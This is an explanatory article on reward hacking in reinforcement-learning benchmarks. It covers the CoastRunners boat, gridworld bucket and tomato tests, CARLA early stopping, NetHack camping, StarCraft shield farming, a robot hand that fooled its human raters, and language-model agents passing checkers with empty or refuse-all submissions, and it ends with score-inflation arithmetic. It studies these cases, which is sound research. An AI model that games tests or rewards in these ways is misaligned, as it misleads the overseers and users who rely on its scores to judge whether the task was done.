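# Reward exploits in benchmarks of learned policies: how they inflate scores and why fixing them lowers the result

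## Policies, rewards and benchmark scores

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical signal called the reward. Researchers have used it to train game-playing programs for video and board games, robot controllers and, more recently, language models that carry out tasks on a computer. They compare these programs using benchmarks, which are fixed tests in which a trained program acts in an environment and receives a score. The score is often the same reward the program learned from. If an unwanted behaviour raises that reward, the program tends to learn it, and its benchmark score rises even though it has become no better at the task. Researchers call this reward hacking, reward gaming or specification gaming.

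The agent is the learning program. At each step it receives an observation of its environment, takes an action and gets a reward. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the first chapter of an introductory guide to the field, defines a policy as the rule the agent uses to choose its actions. A policy can be deterministic, or it can give each action a probability and draw one at random. In current systems the rule is usually a neural network with adjustable parameters. Many writers use "policy" and "agent" interchangeably. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end, such as one race or one game. The return is the sum of the rewards over that episode, though some versions give later rewards less weight. Both the environment and the policy can be random, so the same policy can earn different returns on different episodes. The goal of training is therefore to raise the expected return, J(π), which is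 the average return over all the episodes that the policy π could produce, each weighted by its probability.

One common method repeatedly runs the current policy for a batch of episodes, records its actions and the returns that followed, and slightly adjusts the network's parameters. Each adjustment makes actions more probable if better returns than usual followed them, and less probable if worse ones did. Other methods estimate the return each action will lead to and favour the action with the highest estimate, but they also learn only from the reward. A point gained through a quirk in the scoring therefore changes the parameters in the same way as a point gained through skilful play.

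### The CoastRunners boat

The best-known example comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most players would say the aim is to finish the course quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei explain that the company assumed the points would reflect the informal aim of finishing, and so included the game in an internal benchmark of reinforcement learning systems on racing games.

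The trained agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing its movement to hit them just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track, but it earned more points than it could have by completing the course normally. Its average score was about 20 percent higher than human players', although it did not finish the race. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes the boat as speeding around collecting targets instead of completing the set course.

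In this experiment, the agent scored 1.2 times as much as humans on a racing game. That score is a correct count of points but a badly wrong measure of racing. A reader who saw only the score in a results table would reasonably but wrongly conclude that the agent raced better than people do. Clark and Amodei learned what had happened from the boat's behaviour.

Racing was the intended task, which is what the benchmark's designers wanted done, whether or not the reward captures it. Circling the lagoon was a reward exploit, which is behaviour that earns reward through a flaw in the reward, the environment or the checker (the program that decides whether a task counts as done) instead of through the intended task. Training made circling more probable because it earned reward, and the word "exploit" does not imply that the agent had any intent.

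Krakovna and colleagues point out that when researchers use games only to test learning algorithms, it does not matter whether the agent reaches a high score through a loophole. On that view, the CoastRunners agent's discovery of the lagoon is even a good sign, since a weaker algorithm might never have found it. This seems right about the algorithm, but a score of 1.2 times human is only fair evidence that the algorithm is good at maximising whatever number it receives, and no evidence that the resulting policy can race. Readers are at least as likely to take a benchmark of performance "on racing games" as a measure of racing ability as they are to take it as a measure of reward maximisation.

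### The reward as guide and as judge

What happened in the lagoon did not show in the score because the same reward was used both to guide the agent and to evaluate it. Liu, Singh and colleagues describe these two uses in *Optimal Rewards in Multiagent Teams*. A reward guides the agent because the agent learns or computes its behaviour from it, and it evaluates policies because they are ranked by the total reward they collect. The idea of separating the two uses comes from the optimal reward framework of Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*. In that framework, the designer uses a fixed objective reward only to judge the agent, and can give the agent a different reward to learn from. The best guiding reward is the one that produces the agent that scores highest on the objective reward. Bratman, Singh and colleagues (2012), in *Strong Mitigation*,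 say that the conventional approach "confounds" the two roles by using the objective reward for both.

An agent can do better on the quantity its designer cares about when it is trained on a different reward. *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) gives an example in which a simulated bird moves around a three-by-three grid of dead-end corridors. The designer cares only about how many worms the bird eats. There is always one worm, at the end of a corridor, and when the bird eats it a new worm appears at the end of another. In one experiment, the bird could see the worm only when it was on the same square.

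| Agent | Worms eaten per step |
|---|---|
| Guided by worms eaten alone | 0.0000086 |
| Moving at random | 0.0060 |
| Guided by the best reward the researchers found | 0.0745 |
| Reference agent that tracks where the worm could be | 0.1153 |

The first agent ate, on average, fewer than two worms in 200,000 steps, far worse than wandering at random. The better guiding reward put a small weight (0.147) on eating and a large one (0.989) on actions the bird had not recently taken from its current square. That made the bird search the corridors systematically, and it ate about one worm every 13 steps.

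The advantage of a separate guiding reward depends on the bird's limitations. In a companion experiment the bird could see the worm, and once it could plan eight or more steps ahead, the worm count was already the best possible guiding reward. So these results do not show that designers should always train on a different number from the one they report. Their use for reading benchmarks is in how they separate the score from the guiding reward. The researchers always scored the bird by worms eaten, so a guiding reward that led it astray would have produced a low score. If they had reported the guiding reward instead, a bird that kept moving to neglected squares and ate nothing would have scored well.

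Benchmarks that use one number for both training and scoring lack this protection. While a policy trains, its developers watch the training curve, a plot of average return against training time. The published score is often the average return of the finished policy, which is in effect the last point on that curve. Any behaviour that raises the curve raises the score by the same amount, so agreement between them is no evidence that either is right. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) describes plots from earlier experiments in which the training reward and the reward the designers cared about rise together at first, but then the training reward keeps rising while the other collapses. A plot of the training reward alone would show steady progress.

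A second number is needed, an outcome measure that counts the intended task directly and is kept separate from the reward, such as laps completed or worms eaten. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) builds this separation into a set of small test environments. Each has a reward that the agent receives and a hidden "performance function" that measures what the designers want. One environment is a miniature of CoastRunners. The boat earns 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile in the clockwise direction, while the performance function counts its clockwise motion around the track minus any motion the other way. The boat can earn as much reward by stepping back and forth on a single arrow tile as by sailing around the track, but it makes no progress that way.

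Leike and colleagues trained two standard algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps each. Both learned to collect high reward, but they did so by moving back and forth in place instead of completing the course. In this environment, both behaviors earn the same reward, so the performance function is needed to distinguish them.

An outcome measure is meant to inform readers about the policy, so it hardly matters to them whether it is fair to mark an agent on something it was never told about. Leike and colleagues grant that this can seem unfair and say they chose it deliberately, to illustrate how a misspecified reward typically shows itself and to highlight the problems that come from maximising reward without restriction. A more serious limitation is that someone has to write the measure. Leike and colleagues tailored each performance function to one tiny world, and they note that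 in real applications it exists only implicitly, in the behaviour the designer hopes to see. An outcome measure can also be incomplete. A count of laps would have exposed the failure of the boat in the lagoon, but it would not show that a boat had won by ramming its rivals.

### When a reward is hackable

Skalse and colleagues gave the first formal definition of the problem. They compare two reward functions: a true reward, which captures what the designers want, and a proxy reward, which stands in for it. The pair is hackable if some change of policy, from π to π′, raises the expected return on the proxy while lowering it on the true reward:

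J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π)  and  J_true(π′) < J_true(π)

They illustrate this with a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose each clean room has a true reward of 1, but the proxy gives 1 for a clean attic and nothing for the other rooms. If the robot switches from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning only the attic, its proxy return rises from 0 to 1 while its true return falls from 2 to 1, so this pair of rewards is hackable. If the proxy rewards both the attic and the bedroom, it still ignores the kitchen, but the pair is unhackable because no change that raises the proxy return can leave fewer rooms clean. An incomplete reward is therefore not always dangerous, though it is hard to tell by looking. If the three rooms have true values of 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives 1 for each is safe. If the kitchen's value rises to 3, that proxy is no longer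 safe, because cleaning the attic and bedroom still scores higher than cleaning the kitchen alone, even though the kitchen is now worth more than the other two rooms combined.

The robot in this example either cleans a room or does not, but if policies may also choose at random, with any probabilities, the condition for being unhackable becomes extremely strict. Skalse and colleagues prove that over the set of all such policies, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if both rank every policy identically or one of them rates all policies the same. Practically every benchmark reward is then hackable in principle. A reward counts as hackable if a bad change of policy exists, whether or not training would ever make that change. The label therefore warns of possible damage without indicating how likely or how large it would be.

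*Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls this standard too restrictive and argues that a good definition needs a threshold for the true reward, below which reward hacking has occurred. Under the resulting definition, as stated in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some reference policy is hackable if the policy that maximises the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy does. CoastRunners appears to fit this definition too. If ordinary human play is the reference and finishing the race is the true reward, the boat in the lagoon earns much less true reward than the reference.

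The second definition is probably more useful to someone reading a benchmark, because it depends on whether optimising the proxy left things worse than a sensible baseline. Neither definition covers every inflated score, though. If a boat finishes the race as well as before but also picks up some points it should not have, its proxy return rises but its true return stays the same, so the change meets neither definition. The published score is still too high, and the extra points still count as the product of a reward exploit.

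### Language-model agents

Language models trained by reinforcement learning to carry out tasks fit the same description. The policy is the model. An action is the next piece of text it produces, which may be a command to run or an edit to a file, and an episode is one attempt at a task, such as fixing a bug in a program. The reward commonly comes from a checker at the end of the episode. For programming tasks, the checker is often a test suite, a collection of small programs that run the new code and compare its results with the expected ones. If the checker returns 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the expected return on a task is the probability of passing it. Coding benchmarks usually publish the average of this probability over many tasks, called the pass rate.

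The test suite is a proxy, like the points in CoastRunners. The intended task is to produce working software, but code can pass the tests without working. The result is an unearned pass, a task marked as passed although nobody did the intended work. Developers normally train a model on one set of tasks and report its scores on another, which stops it from memorising the answers. This gives much less protection against a habit of satisfying tests by the wrong means, because the benchmark's checker may reward the same habit. An outcome measure would require someone to check whether the bug is gone, which takes far more time than running the tests.

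## How a reward comes to pay for the wrong behaviour

Designers rarely mean to reward bad behaviour. They write a formula that rewards something that usually goes along with the intended task, and problems arise when a policy can achieve one without the other. This happens in a few recurring ways, which differ in how much a policy can gain and in what a designer has to change to remove the flaw.

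### Bonuses that the agent can collect again

An untrained policy often never reaches the final goal of a task, so it gets no reward to learn from. Designers therefore add smaller rewards, called shaping rewards, for steps along the way. A shaping reward reinforces the wrong behaviour when the agent can earn it repeatedly by undoing a step and taking it again.

The simplest case is the miniature boat race, in which stepping on and off one arrow tile pays as much as doing laps. At 3 points for every two moves, that comes to about 150 points in a 100-step episode, before any charge for time. Leike and colleagues point out that this reward is not potential-shaped, a property that Andrew Ng and colleagues described in 1999. In a potential-shaped reward, the designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), and the bonus for moving from s to s′ is the difference between the two numbers (leaving out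 any discount on later rewards):

bonus = Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

A step back then loses exactly the reward that the step forward earned, and the rewards along any route that returns to the same state add up to zero. The boat race rewards the step forward but has no penalty for the step back. Repairing it this way would require Φ to depend on the number of completed laps as well as position, since otherwise the rewards for a legitimate lap would also add up to zero.

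Games with a running score have the same weakness on a larger scale. In NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987, a player wins, or "ascends", by getting through around 50 levels, fetching an amulet and bringing it back out. Entrants in a 2021 competition at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference submitted programs to attempt this. The organisers ranked entries by number of ascensions, then by median in-game score, then by mean score (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022, *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge*). No entry came close to ascending, so the median score decided the ranking.

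The in-game score rewards killing monsters, collecting gold and going deeper. Among human players it is a fair guide to good play, and the average winning run scores 6.98 million points. But a player can win with as few as 12,200 points, and some experts try to win with as low a score as possible. The competing programs could collect points safely by staying near the entrance. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of researchers' anecdotes, describes many high-scoring agents as "camping" on the early levels and repeatedly killing monsters there.

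Ranking teams by their median score helped make it attractive to stay near the surface. The type of character changed from game to game, and some types, such as the tourist and the healer, are weak. To raise its median, a team had to get more points out of its weak characters, and staying near the surface kept them away from dangerous monsters. This probably contributed to the many deaths from starvation, because a character that does not explore runs out of food. The winning entry had a median of 5,300 points, which Hambro and colleagues put only just above beginner level. They conclude that many teams raised their scores by sacrificing progress into the dungeon, and suggest that a future contest might count achievements instead.

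Dharna and colleagues write that the agents "learned" to camp, which is only partly right. The three best entries were hand-written programs with no neural network, and the best entry in the neural category combined a trained fighting skill with hand-written rules for most other behaviour. So the competitors probably chose at least some of the camping themselves, and the score rewarded camping whether it was chosen or learned.

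Sometimes a designer tries to stop an agent from collecting the same bonus repeatedly and fails. Whidden trained an agent to play the game Pokémon Red and, to encourage exploration, rewarded it for every screen that did not closely match one it had already seen. The program stored each new screen so that it would not be rewarded again. But the starting town has moving water, flowers and people, and their combinations kept producing screens that counted as new, so the agent stayed there. Its novelty score would have been high although it had hardly left the town. Whidden fixed this by raising the threshold for what counted as new.

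### Payment for appearances

The boat race score accurately counts clockwise entries onto arrow tiles, but a reward can also rest on a false count. Leike and colleagues built a second small world in which the agent is supposed to keep tomato plants watered by walking over them. At each step, each watered tomato has a 3 percent chance of drying out. The reward is based on the number of tomatoes that *look* watered to the agent. When the agent steps onto a square with a bucket, it in effect puts the bucket over its head, and every plant looks watered.

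The best policy under this reward is to go to the bucket and stay there. It earns the maximum reward at every step while the plants dry out. After 100 steps without watering, fewer than 5% of the tomatoes that were wet at the start would still be wet. Only the hidden performance function, which counts the tomatoes that are actually watered, would show the failure.

Leike and colleagues ask how an agent is supposed to know that the bucket is a trick and not, say, a device that turns on a sprinkler. The agent cannot tell from the reward alone, because the reward would be the same in both cases. The same problem can arise in any benchmark that measures success through a sensor the agent can affect.

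A policy can exploit a reward even when people, rather than a sensor, judge its behaviour. Dharna and colleagues describe a 2017 experiment in which researchers trained a simulated robot hand from human judgements. People watched pairs of short clips and chose the one that came closer to grasping an object. They saw only one camera angle, and the robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object so that it seemed to be holding it. The reward depended on how the scene looked to the viewer, and creating the appearance of a grasp was easier than grasping the object. The researchers solved this particular problem by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

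### Stopping at a profitable moment

In many benchmarks, the agent can influence when an episode ends. If progress raises the score and mistakes lower it, the agent can score higher by stopping early than by continuing.

One example is CARLA, a driving simulator with a public leaderboard for self-driving software. Its designers wanted cars that complete long routes safely, so they defined the driving score as the percentage of the route completed multiplied by a penalty factor that starts at 1. Under CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*, each infraction multiplied this factor by a number below 1, such as 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian or 0.6 for hitting another vehicle. Two collisions with pedestrians therefore cut the score to a quarter.

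Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, worked out what this rewards. Let L be the length of the route in kilometres, x the fraction of it that the car drives, and I the average factor by which infractions shrink the score per kilometre. The expected driving score is then roughly

DS(x) ≈ 100 · x · I^(xL)

The x in front grows steadily, while I^(xL) shrinks exponentially. Their product has its peak at

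x* = −1 / (L · ln I)

For their own model, Zimmerlin and colleagues estimated I at 0.43 on routes with L of about 10.3, so the peak is at x = 0.115, or about 1.2 kilometres. The best stopping distance, x*L = −1/ln I, does not depend on the length of the route, so a car with this record scores best by stopping after 1.2 kilometres whether the route is 5 kilometres long or 50. On routes of about 10.3 kilometres, a car does best by driving to the end only if it loses no more than about 9 percent of its score per kilometre.

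They then tested it by setting the car's target speed to zero after 1.5 kilometres in two versions of the model, one trained on data from all the simulator's towns and one trained without data from the test town.

| Training data | Stops early | Route completed | Penalty factor | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All towns | No | 68.5% | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| All towns | Yes | 11.5% | 0.43 | 5.10 |
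| Test town withheld | No | 50.2% | 0.10 | 1.08 |
| Test town withheld | Yes | 10.9% | 0.34 | 3.73 |

(CARLA calculates the driving score for each route and then averages, so multiplying the columns does not give the exact score.) Stopping raised the score more than fivefold in one case and more than threefold in the other, without improving the driving. The researchers had cut off most of the route, and with it most of the collisions.

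In this experiment, people worked out the trick of stopping and added it by hand; the network did not learn it. Zimmerlin and colleagues infer that their rivals did something similar, explicitly or implicitly, because no good submission on the leaderboard completed more than about 18 percent of its routes. That inference is a little hasty, since a car that crashes and gets stuck also has low completion. But CARLA's organisers have since confirmed the general pattern, writing that participants had worked out over time that the way to get a high score was to end the simulation partway, which went "against the spirit of the leaderboard".

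In March 2025 the organisers changed the formula. In CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, the penalty factor is

P = 1 / (1 + Σ cⱼ · nⱼ)

where nⱼ is the number of infractions of type j and cⱼ is their weight, such as 1.0 for a pedestrian or 0.7 for a vehicle. If a car commits infractions at a steady rate, and a is the weighted total it would reach over the whole route, its score after a fraction x is 100x / (1 + ax). This rises all the way to x = 1. With a = 5, for example, a car that stops after 11.5 percent of the route scores 7.3, and one that finishes scores 16.7. The new formula is also more lenient, so penalty factors go up overall, and CARLA advises against comparing scores between the two versions. Removing an exploit lowers what the exploit is worth, but the published numbers can still rise if the designers change the scale at the same time.

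Other benchmarks have had the same kind of flaw. *StoreBench* (2026) reports that in its simulated online shop, quitting after 5 of 60 trading windows earned full marks for continuity because the formula divided by the number of windows played.

### Bugs in the simulator

In all of these cases the program did what its designers had written, but sometimes a program does not. In the Atari game Q*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of platforms to complete each level. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, trained policies for it with an evolution strategy. This method makes many copies of a neural network, each with small random changes, plays one game with each copy, and builds the next network from a weighted average of the best scorers. Each round of this experiment made 798 copies and averaged the top 50.

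One of the resulting policies finished the first level and then jumped around, seemingly at random. For reasons the researchers could not explain, the game did not move on to the second level. Instead, the platforms began to blink and the score rose rapidly to nearly a million before time ran out. The benchmark's designers used points to measure how well a policy plays, but these points came from a fault in the game.

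Chrabaszcz and colleagues trained three policies in this way and let each play 30 games. The average scores were 263,242, 16,673 and 5,137. The first is about 20 times the rival algorithm's best Q*bert result in the same experiment (12,775), but almost no game scored close to that average. In 22 of the 30 games the policy failed to trigger the bug and scored low, and the other eight, at nearly a million points each, are enough to account for the whole average. The standard deviation of 433,050 was a sign that scores varied widely. A median would have been closer to the policy's ordinary play, but it would also have hidden the bug.

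A different policy in the same study found an exploit that did not rely on a bug. It lured an enemy into following it off the edge of the platform. The policy lost a life, but the points for killing the enemy were enough to gain a new one, and it repeated the cycle indefinitely. Those points were a repeatable bonus, like the one in the boat race.

Simulators that are neural networks also have this problem, even though no programmer introduced it. Dharna and colleagues describe work by Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), who trained one network to imitate the shooting game Doom and then trained a policy entirely inside the imitation. In some runs, the policy moved in a way that stopped the imitated monsters from ever firing. It scored well in the imitation, but Ha and Schmidhuber explain that such a policy will fail in the real game because it relies on situations that the imitation gets wrong. The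 only protection is to score the policy in the real game, as they set out to do.

### Checkers that accept the wrong work

With language-model agents, the flaw is often in the checker. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, lists three general ways an agent can get the score without doing the work. It can alter the evaluation system, recover hidden answers, or exploit a gap between the task and what the checker tests.

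*CyberChainBench* (2026), which tests agents on smart contracts (programs that hold and transfer money on a blockchain), has a simple example of such a gap. In one type of task, the agent has to demonstrate a known weakness in a simulated copy of the chain. An early version of the reward gave 0.3 points, out of a normal maximum of 1, for any submission that compiled. This shaping reward was meant to encourage agents on their way to a working demonstration, but agents collected it by submitting empty programs. An agent that did nothing else could have averaged 0.3 without demonstrating any weakness. The current version gives points only for a demonstration that works.

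In another type of task, the agent has to repair the weak contract. The benchmark originally checked only that the original attack now failed, so a contract that refused every request also passed. Agents submitted such repairs, which would have made the contract useless to legitimate users. The benchmark now also requires that all the contract's past legitimate transactions still go through.

The same benchmark also scored some answers too low. When agents had to name the type of weakness, the checker accepted only an exact match and gave no credit to correct answers that used a different label. Fixing a checker can therefore raise some scores and lower others.

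An agent can also get credit for the wrong work without exploiting anything. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) describes an agent that wrote all seven software tests it was asked for but put them in a new file, although the grading rules required an existing one. It passed when it should have failed under the benchmark's rules, but the paper attributes this to a mismatch between the task and the checker and does not count it as reward hacking. In a contrasting case, an agent had to compute a code and knew from a clue how the correct code began. It made up an input whose only justification was that it produced the right beginning.

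A checker can have a flaw without distorting the score. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) separates three stages: the benchmark exposes a shortcut, the agent uses it, and the score then overstates what the agent can do. If an answer file is accessible but the agent never reads it, the result is unaffected. The same is true of a suspicious action that changes neither the submission nor the score. This seems the right standard for a single result, though someone has to examine the record of each run to apply it, since finding the flaw shows only that the score could be wrong.

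### Rewards that depend on another agent

When several agents share an environment, the designer also has to decide whose results count towards whose reward. Suppose two agents are trying to reach an exit, and each gets a result of 1 for getting out and 0 for staying inside. An individual reward pays an agent for its own result only, r₁. A summed reward pays both agents the total, r₁ + r₂. A relative reward pays an agent its own result minus the other's, r₁ − r₂. The first agent's reward then looks like this:

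| Outcome | Individual | Summed | Relative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both get out | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Only the first gets out | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the second gets out | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Neither gets out | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the individual reward, the first agent gets 1 point for leaving whether or not the second agent follows, so it loses no reward by blocking the exit behind it. With the summed reward, blocking the exit loses it 1 point, but an agent also gets 1 point for sitting still while the other leaves. With the relative reward, an agent gets more for leaving alone than when both leave, so it gains by stopping the other from getting out.

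Malenfant and Richards (2025), in *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, built a task in which an agent gets no negative reward for keeping a key that its partner also needs. Two agents in a small grid world each have a locked door, but there is only one key, so the first to use it must drop it before the other can open its door. An agent earns an individual reward of 0.5 for opening its own door, and both earn a further 1.0 once both doors are open. Each agent sees only a three-by-three patch of the grid and is not told when its partner has dropped the key, which is why the researchers call the act a hidden gift.

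Agents trained with nine different algorithms all ended up opening both doors less often than agents that acted at random. With four of the algorithms, the agents eventually stopped dropping the key. With three others, the agents learned to open their own doors and so earned more total reward than the random agents. A comparison of total reward would therefore rank these three algorithms above random play, even though both agents succeeded in fewer episodes.

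The reward still favours the intended policy, since two agents that share the key receive 1.5 each and an agent that keeps it receives only 0.5. That policy is hard to learn because dropping the key brings a reward only later, and only if the partner has already learned to use it. When Malenfant and Richards let the agents see their own previous action, the simplest algorithm did learn to share, although not reliably. The task shows what can happen when a reward does not penalise an agent for another agent's failure. An agent that keeps the key loses none of the reward it has already received, and the larger reward for sharing may come too rarely to change its behaviour.

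A benchmark can also leave a whole group's returns out of its score. Melting Pot is a collection of multi-agent games for testing how agents behave among strangers. In its 2023 contest, each team submitted "focal" agents, and the organisers mixed them with "background" agents of their own. According to the *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report*, the organisers ranked teams by the focal agents' average return. The ranking ignored the background agents' returns, much as an individual reward ignores the returns of every other agent.

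The organisers found that some submitted agents coordinated with one another in ways that were antisocial towards the other agents. The appendix describes a milder example from the game Clean Up, in which apples grow only if somebody cleans a river. In one version, the background agents started cleaning once they saw a focal agent clean. The focal agents lined up to recognise one another, got the background agents cleaning, and then did nothing but eat apples. According to the appendix, this is not necessarily antisocial, but the score would not have shown whether it was.

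It is unclear how much of this the agents learned. One of the six best teams submitted hand-written rules for every game, including a rule that lines its agents up along a wall in Clean Up. In a game about territory, its agents used a fixed signal to recognise one another and attacked players who did not give it. Another of the top six said it wanted its agents to cooperate with each other and be ready to betray outsiders. These strategies were sensible under the contest's rules, but they become a problem if a reader takes the ranking as a measure of how cooperative the agents are in general. The appendix recommends also looking at measures other than the focal agents' return.

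**Summed rewards.** Adding all agents' rewards together discourages an agent from harming its partner, because the partner's loss lowers the shared reward as much as its own loss would. But it can also lead to free riding, where an agent is rewarded for doing nothing. Zhao, Tang and colleagues simulated groups of predators hunting a single prey. When the predators shared the reward, some benefited from the hunt without contributing, and the advantage of a larger group levelled off at a small size. Predators with individual rewards did better, especially when the hunt was difficult. Summing also hides each agent's contribution, since a team in which one agent collects 10 points and the other none has the same score as a team in which both collect 5.

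The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (2019) is a benchmark based on the strategy game StarCraft II, in which a team of agents, each controlling one soldier or vehicle, fights a small battle. The designers wanted the team to defeat the enemy quickly, and rewarded it for damaging the enemy's health or shields. But the shields of the Protoss, one of the game's factions, grow back. Mikayel Samvelyan, who led the work, told Dharna and colleagues that the policies learned to exploit this. Instead of finishing off an enemy, they repeatedly let its shields recover and then damaged them again.

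This exploit resembles the one in the boat race, with a living enemy in place of the arrow tile. Killing the enemy ends the rewards, so the team had an incentive to leave its opponent alive. A high damage score could therefore mean that a team fights well or that it avoids winning. Samvelyan gives no figures for how much the cycle added to the score.

**Relative rewards.** In chess it makes sense to pay one player for the other's defeat, because beating the opponent is the intended task. The trouble comes when a designer uses the difference between two agents to measure something else. PAIRED, a training method that Dennis and colleagues introduced in 2020, is an example. It has one agent, the adversary, design practice levels for two others, known as the protagonist and the antagonist. The purpose is to train the protagonist on levels that are hard for it but still possible. To find such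 levels, the method pays the adversary and the antagonist the following amount:

antagonist's return − protagonist's return

If the antagonist does well and the protagonist does badly, the level must be possible and the protagonist must have something to learn from it. That reasoning assumes both agents face the same level. But under the formula, the reward rises by the same amount whether the protagonist scores one point less or the antagonist scores one point more.

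Dharna and colleagues report a trial of the method on a simulated robot whose joints the adversary could make harder to move during an episode. The adversary seemed to tell the two agents apart, applying much stronger forces to the protagonist and making things easy for the antagonist. The difference between the agents grew, so the levels were becoming more useful by the method's own measure, but training did not work. The researchers never established how the adversary recognised the agents. The two may have begun to visit different situations, which would have been enough to tell them apart.

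PAIRED is the closest documented case to a reward for leaving another agent behind, but it is a training method rather than a benchmark, and the difference between the agents was a training signal rather than a published score. No published benchmark appears to contain such a reward in literal form, so the stranding bonus in the calculations below, given when one agent gets out and the other does not, is a constructed example. It is plausible because a designer who wanted to encourage speed could create this bonus by adding a small relative term to an ordinary reward for getting out. The relative column in the table above shows a reward for the first agent only when it leaves alone.

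### Flawed reward or flawed environment

Some of these cases can be traced to a faulty reward and others to a faulty environment, but many could go in either group. The CARLA case fits the first group well, since the organisers changed the formula and left the routes and traffic scenarios as they were. Q*bert fits the second because the game itself malfunctioned.

Early experiments with the StarCraft benchmark show why. Jakob Foerster, another of the researchers, told Dharna and colleagues that rewards were rising and the team thought training was going well. When they watched the battles, they saw that the agents had learned to run out of the area in which the benchmark could control them. StarCraft's built-in computer player then took over and fought quite competently. The researchers were not using shaping rewards at the time, so the reward formula is hard to blame. They fixed the problem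 by changing what happened at the boundary, which makes it look like a flaw in the environment. Dharna and colleagues note that if the researchers had instead penalised the agents whenever the built-in player took over, it would have counted as a flaw in the reward.

Sometimes researchers fix both the environment and the reward. In a simulated game of hide-and-seek from 2020, the playing area at first had no edges, so the hiding team learned to pick up a wall and run away behind it forever. The researchers put walls around the area and added a penalty for leaving it. In CoastRunners, either using targets that did not reappear or giving points for progress along the course could have kept the boat out of the lagoon.

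Whether a reward formula is safe depends on the environment, which determines what an agent can do to earn reward. Rewarding damage to shields is harmless if shields do not grow back, and rewarding tomatoes that look watered is harmless if there is no bucket that makes dry tomatoes look watered. A formula that has worked for years can therefore become exploitable when someone adds a new object or type of opponent, even if the reward is unchanged.

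How scores can be compared depends on whether the designers changed the reward formula or the environment. If they changed only the formula, they can use the new one to rescore recordings of old games, as long as the recordings contain the necessary details. If they changed the environment, the policy has to play again, because the old recordings may contain moves that are no longer possible.

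## The arithmetic of an inflated score

When designers remove a reward exploit and someone trains a new policy on the repaired reward, the published score usually falls. A short calculation shows why we should expect a lower score even when the new policy does the intended task better. The calculation relies on a few assumptions, each of which can fail in practice.

A corrected score can come from three different procedures. Re-scoring applies the corrected reward to the recorded runs. Re-running tests the unchanged policy in the repaired environment. Retraining uses the corrected reward to train a new policy, which is then scored.

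### Splitting the score

Call the original reward, flaw included, the faulty reward. For any policy p, write F(p) for its expected score under the faulty reward and C(p) for its expected score under the corrected one. The difference is the exploit payment X(p), the part of the score that comes from the exploit:

F(p) = C(p) + X(p)

Several papers split rewards this way. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) separates the reward an agent observes from the true reward. In its version of the CoastRunners race, the two agree on most routes, but in the lagoon the observed reward is high and the true reward is zero. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) writes a misspecified reward as a true utility plus an error term. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) subtracts the true score from the proxy score and calls the result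 the signed proxy gap, "signed" because it can be negative. We assume for now that the gap is never negative, so the flaw can make a policy's score too high but never too low.

The subtraction is exact when designers change only the reward formula. As Skalse and colleagues set out, a policy's expected return is a sum over every situation and action. Each term is the reward for taking that action in that situation, multiplied by how often the policy is expected to take it there. Those frequencies depend on the policy and the environment but not on the reward, so deleting one component of the reward formula lowers each policy's score by exactly what that component contributed. If designers change the environment instead, the frequencies change, and C(p) is the score from re-running the policy.

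Someone also has to decide what belongs in C, because the faulty score contains no information about how to split it. To formalize this for rewards between 0 and 1, Everitt and colleagues take any set of true rewards and construct another in which each true reward r becomes 1 − r but the agent observes the same rewards as before. A policy that does well in one case does badly in the other, and the agent cannot tell which case it is in. The split therefore depends on the designers' judgement of the intended task, and an error in that judgement would affect every later step.

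### Why the retrained score lands in between

Let policy a be the best available policy under the faulty reward and policy b the best under the corrected reward. Then

C(a) ≤ C(b) ≤ F(b) ≤ F(a)

The proof takes one line for each inequality:

1. C(a) ≤ C(b), because no policy has a higher corrected score than policy b.
2. C(b) ≤ F(b), because F(b) = C(b) + X(b) and X(b) is not negative.
3. F(b) ≤ F(a), because no policy has a higher faulty score than policy a.

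F(a) is the originally published score, C(a) is the score after re-scoring, and C(b) is the score after retraining. The retrained score therefore lies between the re-scored one and the original.

The exploit payment to policy a is F(a) − C(a). Subtracting C(b) and adding it back gives

X(a) = [F(a) − C(b)] + [C(b) − C(a)]

The first bracket is the fall in the headline score. The second is the real gain from retraining, which is how much better the new policy does than the old one under the corrected reward. Everitt and colleagues call this gain the regret of the old policy, the true reward it misses by not being the best policy. Neither bracket is negative, so the headline score cannot fall by more than the amount the exploit added to the old score, and it falls by less whenever retraining brings a real gain. Using the fall to measure the inflation therefore tends to underestimate it.

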